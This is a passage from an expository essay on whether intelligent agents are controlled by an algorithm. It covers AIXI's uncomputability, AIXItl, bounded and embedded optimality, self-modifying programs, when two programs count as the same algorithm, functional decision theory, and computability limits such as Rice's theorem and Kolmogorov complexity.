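The choice of universal machine affects how well AIXI performs. AIXI has the best weighted average performance over the infinitely many environments in *E*, but it need not do well in each one. The machine determines the weights AIXI starts with, which are called its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally in its actual environment. Adding deliberate exploration can fix this, but the resulting agent no longer maximises the original average.

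### How far AIXI is from having a program

An uncomputable agent might still be limit-computable, meaning that a program could make successive guesses at each of the agent's actions and eventually settle on the right one. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because ordinary machines cannot approximate one that isn't.

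Leike and Hutter found two obstacles, one of which is ties between actions. Suppose a program calculates the values of two actions digit by digit, and so far both are 0.5000. Calculating more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but it can never show that the values are equal. The agent could take either action if they were equally good, but establishing that they are can be very hard. An agent can avoid this problem by settling for any action whose value is within some small margin *ε* of the best.

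The other obstacle comes from environment programs that stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition for an agent with an endless life counted only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever but gives no further reward. Under the original definition, the second action is better because the reward of 1 doesn't count. Leike and Hutter proposed counting every reward the agent receives, as the formulas for *Q* and *W* do. This gives a more sensible answer in this example and is also easier to approximate.

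Their upper bounds for an endless life, in which later rewards count for less, are as follows:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within *ε* of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never gets stuck | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward received | one level higher | limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | two levels higher | one level higher |

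A machine that can look up answers to the halting problem can decide every limit-computable problem. A machine one level higher can also look up whether machines of the first kind halt, and machines at each further level can do the same for those one level below.

Leike and Hutter proved that, on some specially constructed universal machines, the original version of AIXI for an endless life is not limit-computable, even within a certain margin. In their abstract, they state more broadly that AIXI is not limit-computable. For the version that counts every reward, they proved that a near-optimal agent is limit-computable on every universal machine, for any margin above zero. The margin can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older. Their bounds leave open whether the exactly optimal agent is limit-computable.

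This is an improvement, but it still doesn't provide an agent program. An agent has to act, so someone would have to interrupt the limit computation and use its current guess. The interrupted program is an ordinary agent program, but its actions may differ from those of the near-optimal agent. Leike and Hutter note that on some universal machines, no program computes even the near-optimal actions.

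The first row of the table suggests that the trouble comes from what the agent doesn't know about its environment. An agent that knows its environment, and knows that the environment never gets stuck, can compute near-optimal actions. But AIXI has to consider every program, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can filter out the ones that get stuck. The shares *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) may therefore add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter think it is at least as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what happens next, and they examine a cautious agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

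Whether an ending means death or ignorance can change which action is best. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the environment ends before giving it. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3 if an ending means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance and the smallest reward that the agent considers possible is 1.

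On the second interpretation, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below for suitable goals, so its estimates never fall. On the first interpretation, value generally can't be approximated this way if rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter say that being able to approximate value from below does not directly improve the earlier result about near-optimal agents, which remain limit-computable.

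### A version that always halts

Hutter also designed a computable variant of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only agent programs at most *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A bad program could be selected because it overestimates its reward, so AIXI*tl* uses only programs that it has proved never overestimate.

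It finds these proofs before its life begins, by going through every string of a certain length *P* and checking whether the string is a valid proof about some program. After that, each cycle has three steps:

1. Run every admitted program on the history. If one has not answered after *t* steps, stop it and set its estimate to 0.
2. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.
3. Read the next percept and begin again.

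Every pass halts because of the clock. Each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ · *t* steps, and the search for proofs, which runs once, takes about *P*² · 2ᴾ steps. If *l* is 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, and *t* is a million, a single action takes about 10³⁶ steps. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years. The search for proofs would take even longer, since a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

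Yet the text of AIXI*tl* is short. It contains the search procedure and the three limits, but none of the programs that it will run. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits, in the sense that its estimates are at least as high, if there is a short enough proof that the program never overestimates. A program may act very well without anyone being able to prove much about it, so the result may not cover it.

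An earlier idea was to limit the environments rather than the agents. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter worked out that the resulting agent would also need about 2ˡ times as much time as its competitors, and that those competitors would be weak. In chess, it would beat only players that search every continuation, and those play very poorly in a reasonable amount of time.

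These ideas have not led to a practical agent. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, confirm that neither AIXI nor the measure Υ is computable. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Giving less weight to slow environment programs can restore computability, though the resulting agents are still impractical. Genewein and colleagues write that the current practice of training large models to predict a huge variety of text can be viewed as a limited approximation to AIXI's predictions, but they leave open how far such models also approximate its planning.

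### Starting from the machine

AIXI*tl* is an attempt to make an ideal agent computable. In 1995, Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian instead started with a particular computer and asked which of the programs it can run is best. They called this standard bounded optimality.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, restate the definition. At each step of the interaction, the agent's program runs for a fixed slice of time, such as a hundredth of a second, picking up where it left off. If it has no action ready at the end of the slice, the agent takes a default action. The value of a program *π* is

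*V*(*π*, *Q*) = Σ *p*(*q*) · *u*(*h*(*π*, *q*)), summed over every environment *q* in a set *Q*

where *p*(*q*) is the probability of the environment, *h*(*π*, *q*) is the history that the program and the environment produce together, and *u* is the utility of that history. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among those that the machine can run.

Suppose one program needs three time slices to find a perfect action worth 10, while another produces an action worth 4 in every slice, and default actions are worth nothing. Over three slices, the first program earns 10 and the second earns 12, so the second is better. On a computer three times as fast, the first program finishes in every slice and earns 30. So the best program depends on the hardware, but the definition of AIXI doesn't include the agent's hardware.

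If the machine's memory is finite, a bounded-optimal agent always has a program, because only finitely many programs fit in the memory and at least one of them must have the highest value. This argument doesn't show how to find that program. Orseau and Ring combine bounded optimality with a universal mixture of environments like AIXI's, and they note that the definition is uncomputable but the agent it picks out is computable. The same thing happens in much simpler cases. A given Turing machine either halts or doesn't, so one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" correctly answers whether it halts. Both are trivial to run, even if nobody knows which is right.

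### When the world runs the program

Bounded optimality still treats the agent's program as outside the world. The environment can respond to the agent's actions, but it cannot damage the agent's memory or rewrite its code. AIXI has a more extreme version of this problem. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot regard itself as part of the world or consider a world that contains another AIXI. They cite *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* as a recent extension of the theory that allows both.

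Orseau and Ring had approached the problem from the side of the hardware. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then alter them, while an outside device still did the agent's computing. Then they removed the outside device and let the environment do the computing as well. The agent no longer needs a separate time limit, since the environment determines how much computing it gets. What remains is a limit of *l* bits on the initial program, which represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write. The value of a history is

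*V*(*π*₁…*πₜ₋₁*) = Σ *ρ*(*πₜ* | *π*₁…*πₜ₋₁*) · (*γₜ* · *u*(*π*₁…*πₜ*) + *V*(*π*₁…*πₜ*)), summed over every possible *πₜ*

Here *πₜ* is the contents of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, and *ρ* is the probability that the world produces those contents from the earlier ones. The function *u* again measures utility, and *γₜ* is the importance of step *t*. The best agent is the initial program *π*₁ with the highest value. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations, because the agent and the world affect each other by changing what is stored in the same place.

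Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The agent starts as a pattern in a small square. Its utility is 1 while a certain part of the pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest, and it may have to detect gliders and avoid them.

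Two programs with the same agent function always get the same Υ, but here they can perform differently. One may occupy more cells and be easier to hit, or the environment may respond to the code itself. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent the full reward.

The grid also makes it harder to say what the agent's program controls. The programmers choose the initial pattern, and from then on the grid's rule determines every change, both in the agent and around it. We can learn as little about this particular agent from the rule as we can about a particular computer from the fetch-execute cycle. The initial pattern is informative, but it may soon spread, break up or merge with its surroundings until nobody can say where the agent ends.

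When a digital computer's hardware works properly, its circuits, the initial contents of its memory and its inputs determine every action of an agent running on it. (A source of random numbers counts as one more input.) The circuits and initial memory have a finite description, so such an agent always has a program, however badly it pursues its goals. AIXI has an exact definition and pursues its goal as well as possible on average, but no program can compute its actions. Every intelligent agent that anyone has built on a digital computer can therefore be described as controlled by an algorithm, but some that mathematicians have defined cannot.

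## If the program can change, which algorithm is the agent's?

An agent that runs on a digital computer always has a program, but that program can change. Owners install updates, files arrive over the network, and some programs rewrite parts of themselves. The LessWrong reply treated the fetch-execute cycle, which stays fixed through these changes, as the single algorithm that controls the machine.

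### A rule that never changes

Let *sₜ* be everything stored in a computer at step *t*, including a note of which instruction comes next, and let *iₜ* be whatever arrives from outside at that step. The processor's circuits determine a rule U such that

*sₜ₊₁* = U(*sₜ*, *iₜ*)

Applying U once is one turn of the fetch-execute cycle. The formula resembles Knuth's rule *f* with an input added. It has no separate symbol for the program, because the program is part of *s*. Changing the program therefore changes *s* but not U.

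A toy machine shows how this works. It has three memory cells, A, B and C. Cells A and B hold instructions, and C holds a number. The processor carries out the instruction in A, then the one in B, then the one in A again, and so on. The instructions are stored as numbers too:

| Code | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | add 1 to the number in C |
| 2 | double the number in C |
| 3 | if C holds 3 or more, write 2 in A |
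| 4 | write the latest input in A |

Suppose the cells start out holding 1, 3 and 0:

| Step | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | C is below 3, so no change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | C is below 3, so no change | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | C has reached 3, so write 2 in A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | double | 2 | 3 | 6 |
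| 8 | write 2 in A again | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | double | 2 | 3 | 12 |

We can describe the entire run as governed by a single algorithm, which consists of the list of codes and the rule about taking turns. Step 6 doesn't change either of them. We can also describe the run as two programs in succession. The program "1, 3" counted up to 3 and then overwrote its own first instruction, and the program "2, 3" has been doubling ever since.

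Both descriptions are true. They match on every row of the table, so no observation of the machine could favour one over the other. They differ only in whether "the program" means the rule that leads from each row to the next or the contents of columns A and B.

The numbers in C also fit a program that never changes: "add 1 if the number is below 3, and otherwise double it." Any self-modifying program has an unchanging counterpart, because one can store the changeable instructions as data and write a fixed program that reads them.

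### Downloaded code

Now suppose the cells start with 1, 4 and 0. The instruction in B copies the latest input into A, so someone outside the machine chooses what it does next. If the inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 2, the number in C goes from 0 to 1, then to 2, 4, 5 and 10. U handles each new instruction as an input, just as a processor handles a newly installed chess program.

Nobody can predict these numbers from the starting memory alone, but anyone who also has the inputs can work them out using the same list of codes as before. Ammon expects some systems to change their own finite descriptions and so outgrow any machine fixed in advance. In the toy machine, the description in cell A changes, but the description of U is complete before the first input arrives. Only the input is unknown in advance, which was also true of the balance machine, whose program never changed.

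### Why the fixed rule says so little

Every computer of one design has the same U, so U cannot explain why one laptop might spend the day playing chess while another of the same model calculates wages. Likewise, if the toy machine starts with 2, 3 and 0 instead of 1, 3 and 0, it doubles zero for ever, even though it follows the same list of codes.

Occasionally the explanation for a computer's behavior lies in the processor rather than the program. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong, whichever program was running. If a spreadsheet and a physics simulation shared an error because of this flaw, reading either program would not have revealed the cause.

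Between the processor and the program that a user sees, there are often further layers. Many people write chess programs in Python, a language that usually runs through an interpreter, a program that reads another program's text and carries it out. Each layer has its own fixed rule, and treats everything above it as data:

| Level | Fixed rule | Data | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | the fetch-execute cycle | the interpreter, the chess program and the position | Why do unrelated programs make the same error in division? |
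| Interpreter | the rules of Python | the chess program and the position | Why did the chess program stop at line 40? |
| Application | the search for a good move | the position | Why did the computer give up a bishop? |

These descriptions don't compete, because each higher one follows from the one below together with what is in memory. The toy machine makes this exact. Let *h*(*s*) be the number in C, and let *P*(*c*) be *c* + 1 if *c* is below 3 and 2*c* otherwise. In the run that starts with 1, 3 and 0, whenever it is A's turn,

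*h*(U(U(*s*))) = *P*(*h*(*s*))

Running the machine for two steps and then reading C gives the same number as reading C first and then applying *P*. When C holds 2, both give 3. The equation fails if the machine starts with 2, 3 and 0, because C stays at 0 while *P*(0) is 1. So *P* is informative because it isn't true of every machine with this U.

A description can also be too low-level to capture distinctions that people want to make. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) considers Euclid's algorithm on a Turing machine that writes numbers as tally marks. The natural way to divide tally marks is to subtract repeatedly, so the version that divides and the version that subtracts become the same machine, and nobody could tell from its rule table which one the programmer had in mind.

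For an agent whose program changes, the best level of description depends on the period being explained. For one chess move, the chess program is enough. If the program learns by adjusting stored numbers, the learning procedure stays fixed while the numbers change, so it can serve as the single algorithm for a year of play. If the owner then replaces the chess program with a different one, only the layers beneath it stay the same. A lower level nearly always provides a single algorithm for a longer period, but the lower the level, the less the algorithm reveals about what the agent will do.

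### When two programs are the same algorithm

Suppose an update only renames a few variables or makes a slow part faster. To say whether the agent still has the same algorithm, we need to know when two programs express the same one. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. At one, every program is its own algorithm, so renaming a variable produces a new one. At the other, all programs that compute the same function express the same algorithm, so the minimax player and the table player would share one.

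Most people want something in between. The computer scientist Robin Milner regarded an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (Bergstra and Middelburg, 2014) uses the name "Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis" for the claim that some equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion. An equivalence relation sorts programs into separate groups. Every program is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X is equivalent to Z.

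Blass and colleagues argue that no such relation exists. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for one while admitting that the problem was "probably pie-in-the-sky".

Blass and colleagues argue partly from the fact that competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Most mathematicians call the division version "the Euclidean algorithm", although Euclid gave the subtraction version. There are reasons to call the subtraction version a different algorithm, since it is slower and a child who hasn't learned to divide can follow it. Another variant, which people also call Euclid's algorithm, uses the distance to the nearest multiple instead of the ordinary remainder. For 8 and 5, ordinary division leaves 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the variant leaves 2, 1 and 0, because 8 is only 2 away from 10. Blass and colleagues add that if one person invents an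 algorithm and another later modifies it, the inventor is more likely than the modifier to say that the two versions are the same.

One person may also give different answers for different purposes. Suppose program Q turns one text into another, and program P works on the result. We can run Q once and store its entire output for P, which is fast but may take a lot of memory. Or we can rerun Q from the beginning each time P needs a character and keep only that character, which saves memory but takes much longer. A programmer with plenty of time and memory might call the difference an implementation detail, but someone programming a very small device could not dismiss it that way.

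Their most damaging argument concerns chains of small changes. To alphabetize exam papers, Andreas Blass divides the pile into equal stacks of three to five papers. The number of stacks is always a power of 2, so with 48 papers he starts with 16 stacks of three. He sorts each stack by inserting the papers one at a time where they belong, then merges the stacks in pairs until one is left.

The lower limit of three is only a convenience. In general, a stack may hold at least *s* papers but fewer than 2*s*. If *s* is 1, each stack holds one paper, so nearly all the work is merging, and the method is mergesort. If *s* is 25, all 48 papers stay in one stack, and the method is insertion sort. Raising *s* by one hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But if it never does, and sameness is transitive, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm. Textbooks have good reason to treat them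 as different, since insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 papers in random order, while mergesort needs fewer than 10,000.

This is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. The chain casts doubt on the idea that one precise relation, suited to all purposes, determines when two programs express the same algorithm. It doesn't show that there are no algorithms, any more than the puzzle shows that there are no heaps. Mergesort and insertion sort are clearly different, and a program with its variables renamed is clearly the same for nearly every purpose. But the number of algorithms an agent has depends on which relation someone chooses for counting them.

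### Two ways of making the notion precise

Middelburg (2024), in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*, makes such a choice for classical algorithms. He starts with what he calls a proto-algorithm, which is roughly a flowchart together with the meaning of each operation and test in it. He then defines three ways in which proto-algorithms can match:

| Relation | What has to match |
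|---|---|
| Isomorphism | the whole flowchart and its meaning, apart from names and coding |
| Algorithmic equivalence | each can imitate the other step by step, including the tests |
| Computational equivalence | each can imitate the other if we ignore the tests |

Each relation in the table is looser than the one above it. For example, if two branches of a flowchart end in separate copies of the same operation, redirecting both to one copy gives a flowchart that is algorithmically equivalent to the original but not isomorphic to it. Middelburg thinks that algorithmic equivalence is probably the right relation, and that an algorithm is a class of proto-algorithms equivalent in this sense.

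Taken literally, his definition allows a lot of translation between programs. A program that adds 1 to a whole number in one step is equivalent to a program that adds 2, because anyone can recover either answer from the other. If we rule this out and require both programs to start from the same input, Euclid's method by division and his method by subtraction are different algorithms, because they take different numbers of steps for 252 and 105. In the chain of sorting methods, each change in the size of the stacks also produces a different algorithm. Middelburg's relation avoids the puzzle about heaps by counting nearly every small change as a change of algorithm, which makes it precise but much stricter than ordinary speech.

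Another approach is to measure how different two programs are. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers procedures that rewrite any program as one that computes the same function, for instance by deleting comments. For any two programs that compute the same function, some chain of these procedures turns one into the other. The complexity of a chain is the Kolmogorov complexity of its most complex procedure, and the distance between two programs is the complexity of the simplest chain between them.

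For every function, there is no upper limit on the distance between two programs that compute it. If there were a limit, finitely many procedures would be enough to reach every program for the function from any one of them. A machine could then list exactly the programs that compute the function by applying those procedures in every possible order, but Doubrovinski shows that no machine can list them.

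Doubrovinski's distance counts only the most complex procedure in a chain, so small steps never add up. Mergesort is therefore no further from insertion sort than the widest gap between neighbours on the chain of sorting methods. Middelburg's relation breaks this chain, while Doubrovinski's distance keeps its ends close together. For any function defined on infinitely many inputs, not even a procedure given correct answers to the halting problem could roughly estimate the distance.

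Middelburg's 2024 definition does not cover parallel or interactive algorithms. This is a serious gap for a theory of agents, because agents interact with their surroundings and often run many processes at once.

### Many processes at once

A laptop with eight processor cores runs eight fetch-execute cycles at once, so even at the lowest level it is not obvious that one algorithm controls the machine. Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg (2013) prove in *Reactive Turing machines* that a single machine can take the place of several. A reactive Turing machine has a finite rule table like any Turing machine, but each line of the table also specifies whether the step is internal or visible from outside. For example, sending or receiving a symbol along a channel is a visible step.

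In one of their examples, a machine sends out an endless series of rows of tally marks, each ending with the sign #: 1#, 11#, 111# and so on. A second machine receives these rows, discards those with an odd number of marks and passes on the rest. Together they produce 11#, 1111#, 111111# and so on. A single machine could produce the same rows by adding two marks each time.

The general theorem covers any two reactive Turing machines that run side by side, whatever channels connect them. Since the replacement is itself a reactive Turing machine, one can repeat the procedure for three machines, or for any finite number. The replacement works in a loop:

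1. Read from the tape a code for the current states of both machines.
2. Work out every step that either machine, or the two together, could take next.
3. Offer all of these steps at once.
4. When one of them happens, write down the new states and return to the beginning.

It is enough to store the states as data because the number of possible next steps never exceeds a fixed limit.

Baeten and colleagues require the replacement to leave the same choices open at the same moments, not just to allow the same sequences of visible steps. For example, one drinks machine might take a coin and then let the customer choose tea or coffee, while another takes a coin and internally selects which of the two the customer can have. Both allow the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but only the first guarantees that a customer who wants tea can get it. The replacement also must not introduce endless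 internal activity that the original machines lacked.

Many concurrent processes can therefore count as one algorithm, in the sense that one finite rule table produces the same interactions. But the table determines only which steps are possible. If two cores are both ready to write to the same memory cell, the combined machine allows either order, and something else determines which core goes first. Replacing two machines with one also doesn't show that the originals were a single machine. A description that keeps the filter separate is more useful for finding out why the rows with odd numbers of marks disappear.

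The same theory includes a formal counterpart of downloaded code. Its universal machine, like the universal persistent Turing machine, receives as input a description of the machine it is to imitate. A fixed rule table allows only a limited number of different steps at any moment, so no single machine can imitate every other exactly, as the strict standard requires. Baeten and colleagues construct one universal machine for each limit on the number of steps. They also construct a single machine that imitates all the others, but only by allowing it endless internal activity that the original may not have.

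### Decisions that depend on which algorithm it is

For most purposes, it does little harm if "which algorithm?" has several good answers, but functional decision theory is an exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed this account of rational choice, in which an agent decides as if choosing the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also compute. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes agents as instances of a decision algorithm combined with beliefs and values.

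The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action brings about, so it takes both boxes. The $1,000,000 is already in place or not, and either way the open box adds $1,000.

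Suppose, though, that the predictor made its forecast by running your decision algorithm. If the algorithm's output is "take one box", it was also "take one box" when the predictor ran it, and you get $1,000,000. If the output is "take both", you get $1,000. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. In general, it ranks an action *A* by

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S* † *A*) · *u*(*A*, *S*), summed over every possible state of the world *S*

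where *u* is the value of the result, and *P*(*S* † *A*) is the probability that the world would be in state *S* if the agent's algorithm had output *A*.

The choice of level matters in practice. If we took the algorithm to be the processor's rule U, an agent would have to imagine every computer of its design behaving differently. If we took it to be everything in a person's brain, almost nothing else in the world would compute the same function, so the theory would give much the same advice as causal decision theory. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, separates the person from the algorithm for this reason. He writes that the predictor's earlier calculation could well have contained a person's way of deciding a simple problem, though it did not contain a person who has felt the wind on their face.

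William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except for its signs. When you enter 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in the foreign country write positive numbers with a minus sign, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary. If so, functional decision theory's advice to take one box or both depends on an arbitrary interpretation of what happens inside the predictor.

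One possible answer is that the calculators are connected under either interpretation. Anyone who knows what one displays can work out what the other will display, and they count as the same under Middelburg's definition because it allows translation. A decision-maker needs to know how the predictor's output depends on the agent's, whether or not we call the two algorithms "the same".

MacAskill anticipates this move and expects the same difficulty to arise again for similar algorithms and for any account of how one output depends on another. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where you come from. Its forecast is then somewhat correlated with your choice, although it has run nothing like your algorithm. An agent following functional decision theory is supposed to ignore such correlations, so the theory needs a way to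 distinguish them from genuine dependence.

MacAskill also imagines a series of cases in which a mere physical cause of people's choices gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must switch the theory's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Defenders can point out that every theory of choice has sharp switches of some kind, since a tiny change in the value of one option can make it better than another. This reply weakens the objection somewhat, but it doesn't establish where in the series the switch occurs.

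Another difficulty is that the theory requires working out what would follow if an algorithm had given an output that it mathematically cannot give. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that the theory's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests replacing them with the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*", which is possible because some agents do choose *A*. This would presumably also make it less important to identify algorithms, because a predictor can find out what kind of agent someone is without running any algorithm.

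Some defenders reply that they already need a fact about which computation a system runs, because they think consciousness and suffering depend on it. This gives them a reason to hope there is such a fact, but doesn't show that there is one. The problem hardly comes up in simplified models, where the agent and its surroundings are exactly defined mathematical objects and the agent chooses by looking for proofs about what follows from each of its possible outputs.

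The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Suppose the agent is a program and the predictor runs an exact copy of it on the same type of computer. We get the same algorithm for both machines under any interpretation, as long as we apply the same one to each. The calculators seemed puzzling because they differ physically and come from countries with different customs. A predictor that simulates a human brain on a computer is more like the calculators, because the brain and the computer have no physical states in common and someone has to choose how to translate between them.

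## Does having an algorithm limit what an agent can do?

The LessWrong reply ended by claiming that nobody can bound the problems an intelligence might solve, because an intelligence can modify its own programming. This is correct if it means only that no general method can tell from a program what it will achieve, which a theorem from the 1950s proves. A self-modifying agent still has limits, because several limits apply to every program, including programs that rewrite themselves.

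### Rice's theorem

Call a property of programs behavioural if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Never losing at tic-tac-toe is behavioural, while fitting on one page is not. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. (Rice's version is about the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the argument for functions is much the same.)

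The proof turns any such test into a test for halting. Suppose someone had a test that determined whether a program never loses at tic-tac-toe, where failing to move counts as losing. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input *x*, write a program T that responds to each position as follows:

1. Run M on *x* and ignore the result.
2. Find a move by minimax and play it.

If M halts on *x*, T plays perfectly after a delay. If M runs forever, T never moves, so it loses. Applying the test to the text of T would therefore determine whether M halts on *x*, and no algorithm can do that for every M and *x*.

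The same trick works for other properties. If a program that never answers lacks the property, step 2 should run a program that has it. If a program that never answers has the property, as it does when the property is never making an illegal move, step 2 should run a program that lacks it. T then has the property exactly when M never halts.

Whether an agent pursues a goal depends on its agent function, which specifies what it would do in various circumstances. For any given goal, some programs pursue it and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no general procedure can always determine correctly from a program's text whether it pursues that goal. The same limit applies to determining whether a program solves a given problem. The theorem would not apply directly if the definition of pursuing a goal also referred to the program's text, for example by requiring the program to search through possible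 moves.

The difficulty remains even if we consider only programs that always halt, as Rice also showed. Given M and *x*, one can write a program that takes a number *n*, runs M on *x* for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts for every *n*, but finding out whether it ever outputs 1 requires solving the halting problem for M and *x*.

These results apply to methods that must work for every program. Rice added that there will be "special methods for particular functions". There are only 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board with crosses, noughts and blanks, so anyone can check a program that looks up its moves in a table. A tool called T2 has proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. A checker can also get around the theorem by rejecting some harmless programs. Some compilers, for example, reject every program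 that they cannot show to be free of a certain kind of error, so every program they accept is free of that error.

An agent that runs whatever it downloads is hard to predict in general, because predicting it means predicting the downloaded program too. An agent that accepts only programs with a proof attached also modifies itself, but it may be much easier to predict.

### What no download can change

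If we ignore limits on memory and time, a computer can acquire the ability to compute any computable function by downloading a program for it. To that extent, the reply is right that the fetch-execute cycle doesn't confine the machine to particular problems. But no finite number of downloads would let it solve the halting problem. The agent's original program and everything it has received make up one finite text, which a Turing machine could have started with, and no Turing machine can solve it. An endless supply of the right advice would make a solution possible, but nobody has such a supply.

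This limit applies to problems with infinitely many cases. An agent might still answer any single yes-or-no question correctly, by reasoning, by luck or because someone told it the answer.

Real computers also have finite memory, which imposes a much tighter limit. A machine with 10 bits of storage, including the record of which instruction comes next, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Suppose it takes no input and each state determines the next. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has gone through 1,025 states, counting the first, so at least one state has occurred twice. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again. For example, if the state at step 300 is the same as the state at step 40, the machine will repeat the same 260 steps forever.

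The halting problem for such machines is therefore solvable. If a machine with 10 bits hasn't halted after 1,024 steps, it never will. For a machine with *k* bits, 2ᵏ steps are enough. The test needs little extra memory, just a copy of the machine and a counter of *k* + 1 bits, but it can take too long to be practical. With 100 bits, a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second might need 40,000 years. With a million bits (125 kilobytes), the number of possible states has 301,030 digits.

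A machine with even a tiny memory can produce output that never repeats by copying an endless input stream that never repeats. But a machine with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states. There are 2,048 possible sequences of 11 coin tosses, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same state, and it can't correctly reproduce both afterwards.

Russell and Norvig count agent programs in the same way in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their textbook. A machine with *k* bits of storage can hold exactly 2ᵏ different programs, or 1,024 if it has 10 bits. One could find the best program by testing them all, though they grant that this might not be feasible for large *k*. Their count also covers self-modification, because an agent that rewrites its memory, or fills it with downloaded code, only moves from one of the 2ᵏ programs to another.

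An agent could get past this limit by acquiring more storage, such as another disk, but the supply may be limited. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information.

### How much a download can add

Kolmogorov complexity, which sets the weights of environments in the universal intelligence score, also applies to strings. For a string *x*, *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, since a program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program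 more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the universal machine changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other.

No program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a chosen number. That number can be far greater than the program's length and still be quick to write down, as a large power of 10 is. The program would then be a short description of a string that has no short description, which is a contradiction.

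One basic property of *K*, which Hutter lists with several others, limits what an agent can produce. For any computable function *f*,

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that depends on neither *x* nor *f*. To see why, take the shortest program for *x* and the shortest program for *f*, and add a short instruction to run the first and feed its result to the second. The whole thing is a program that prints *f*(*x*), so the shortest program for *f*(*x*) can't be longer.

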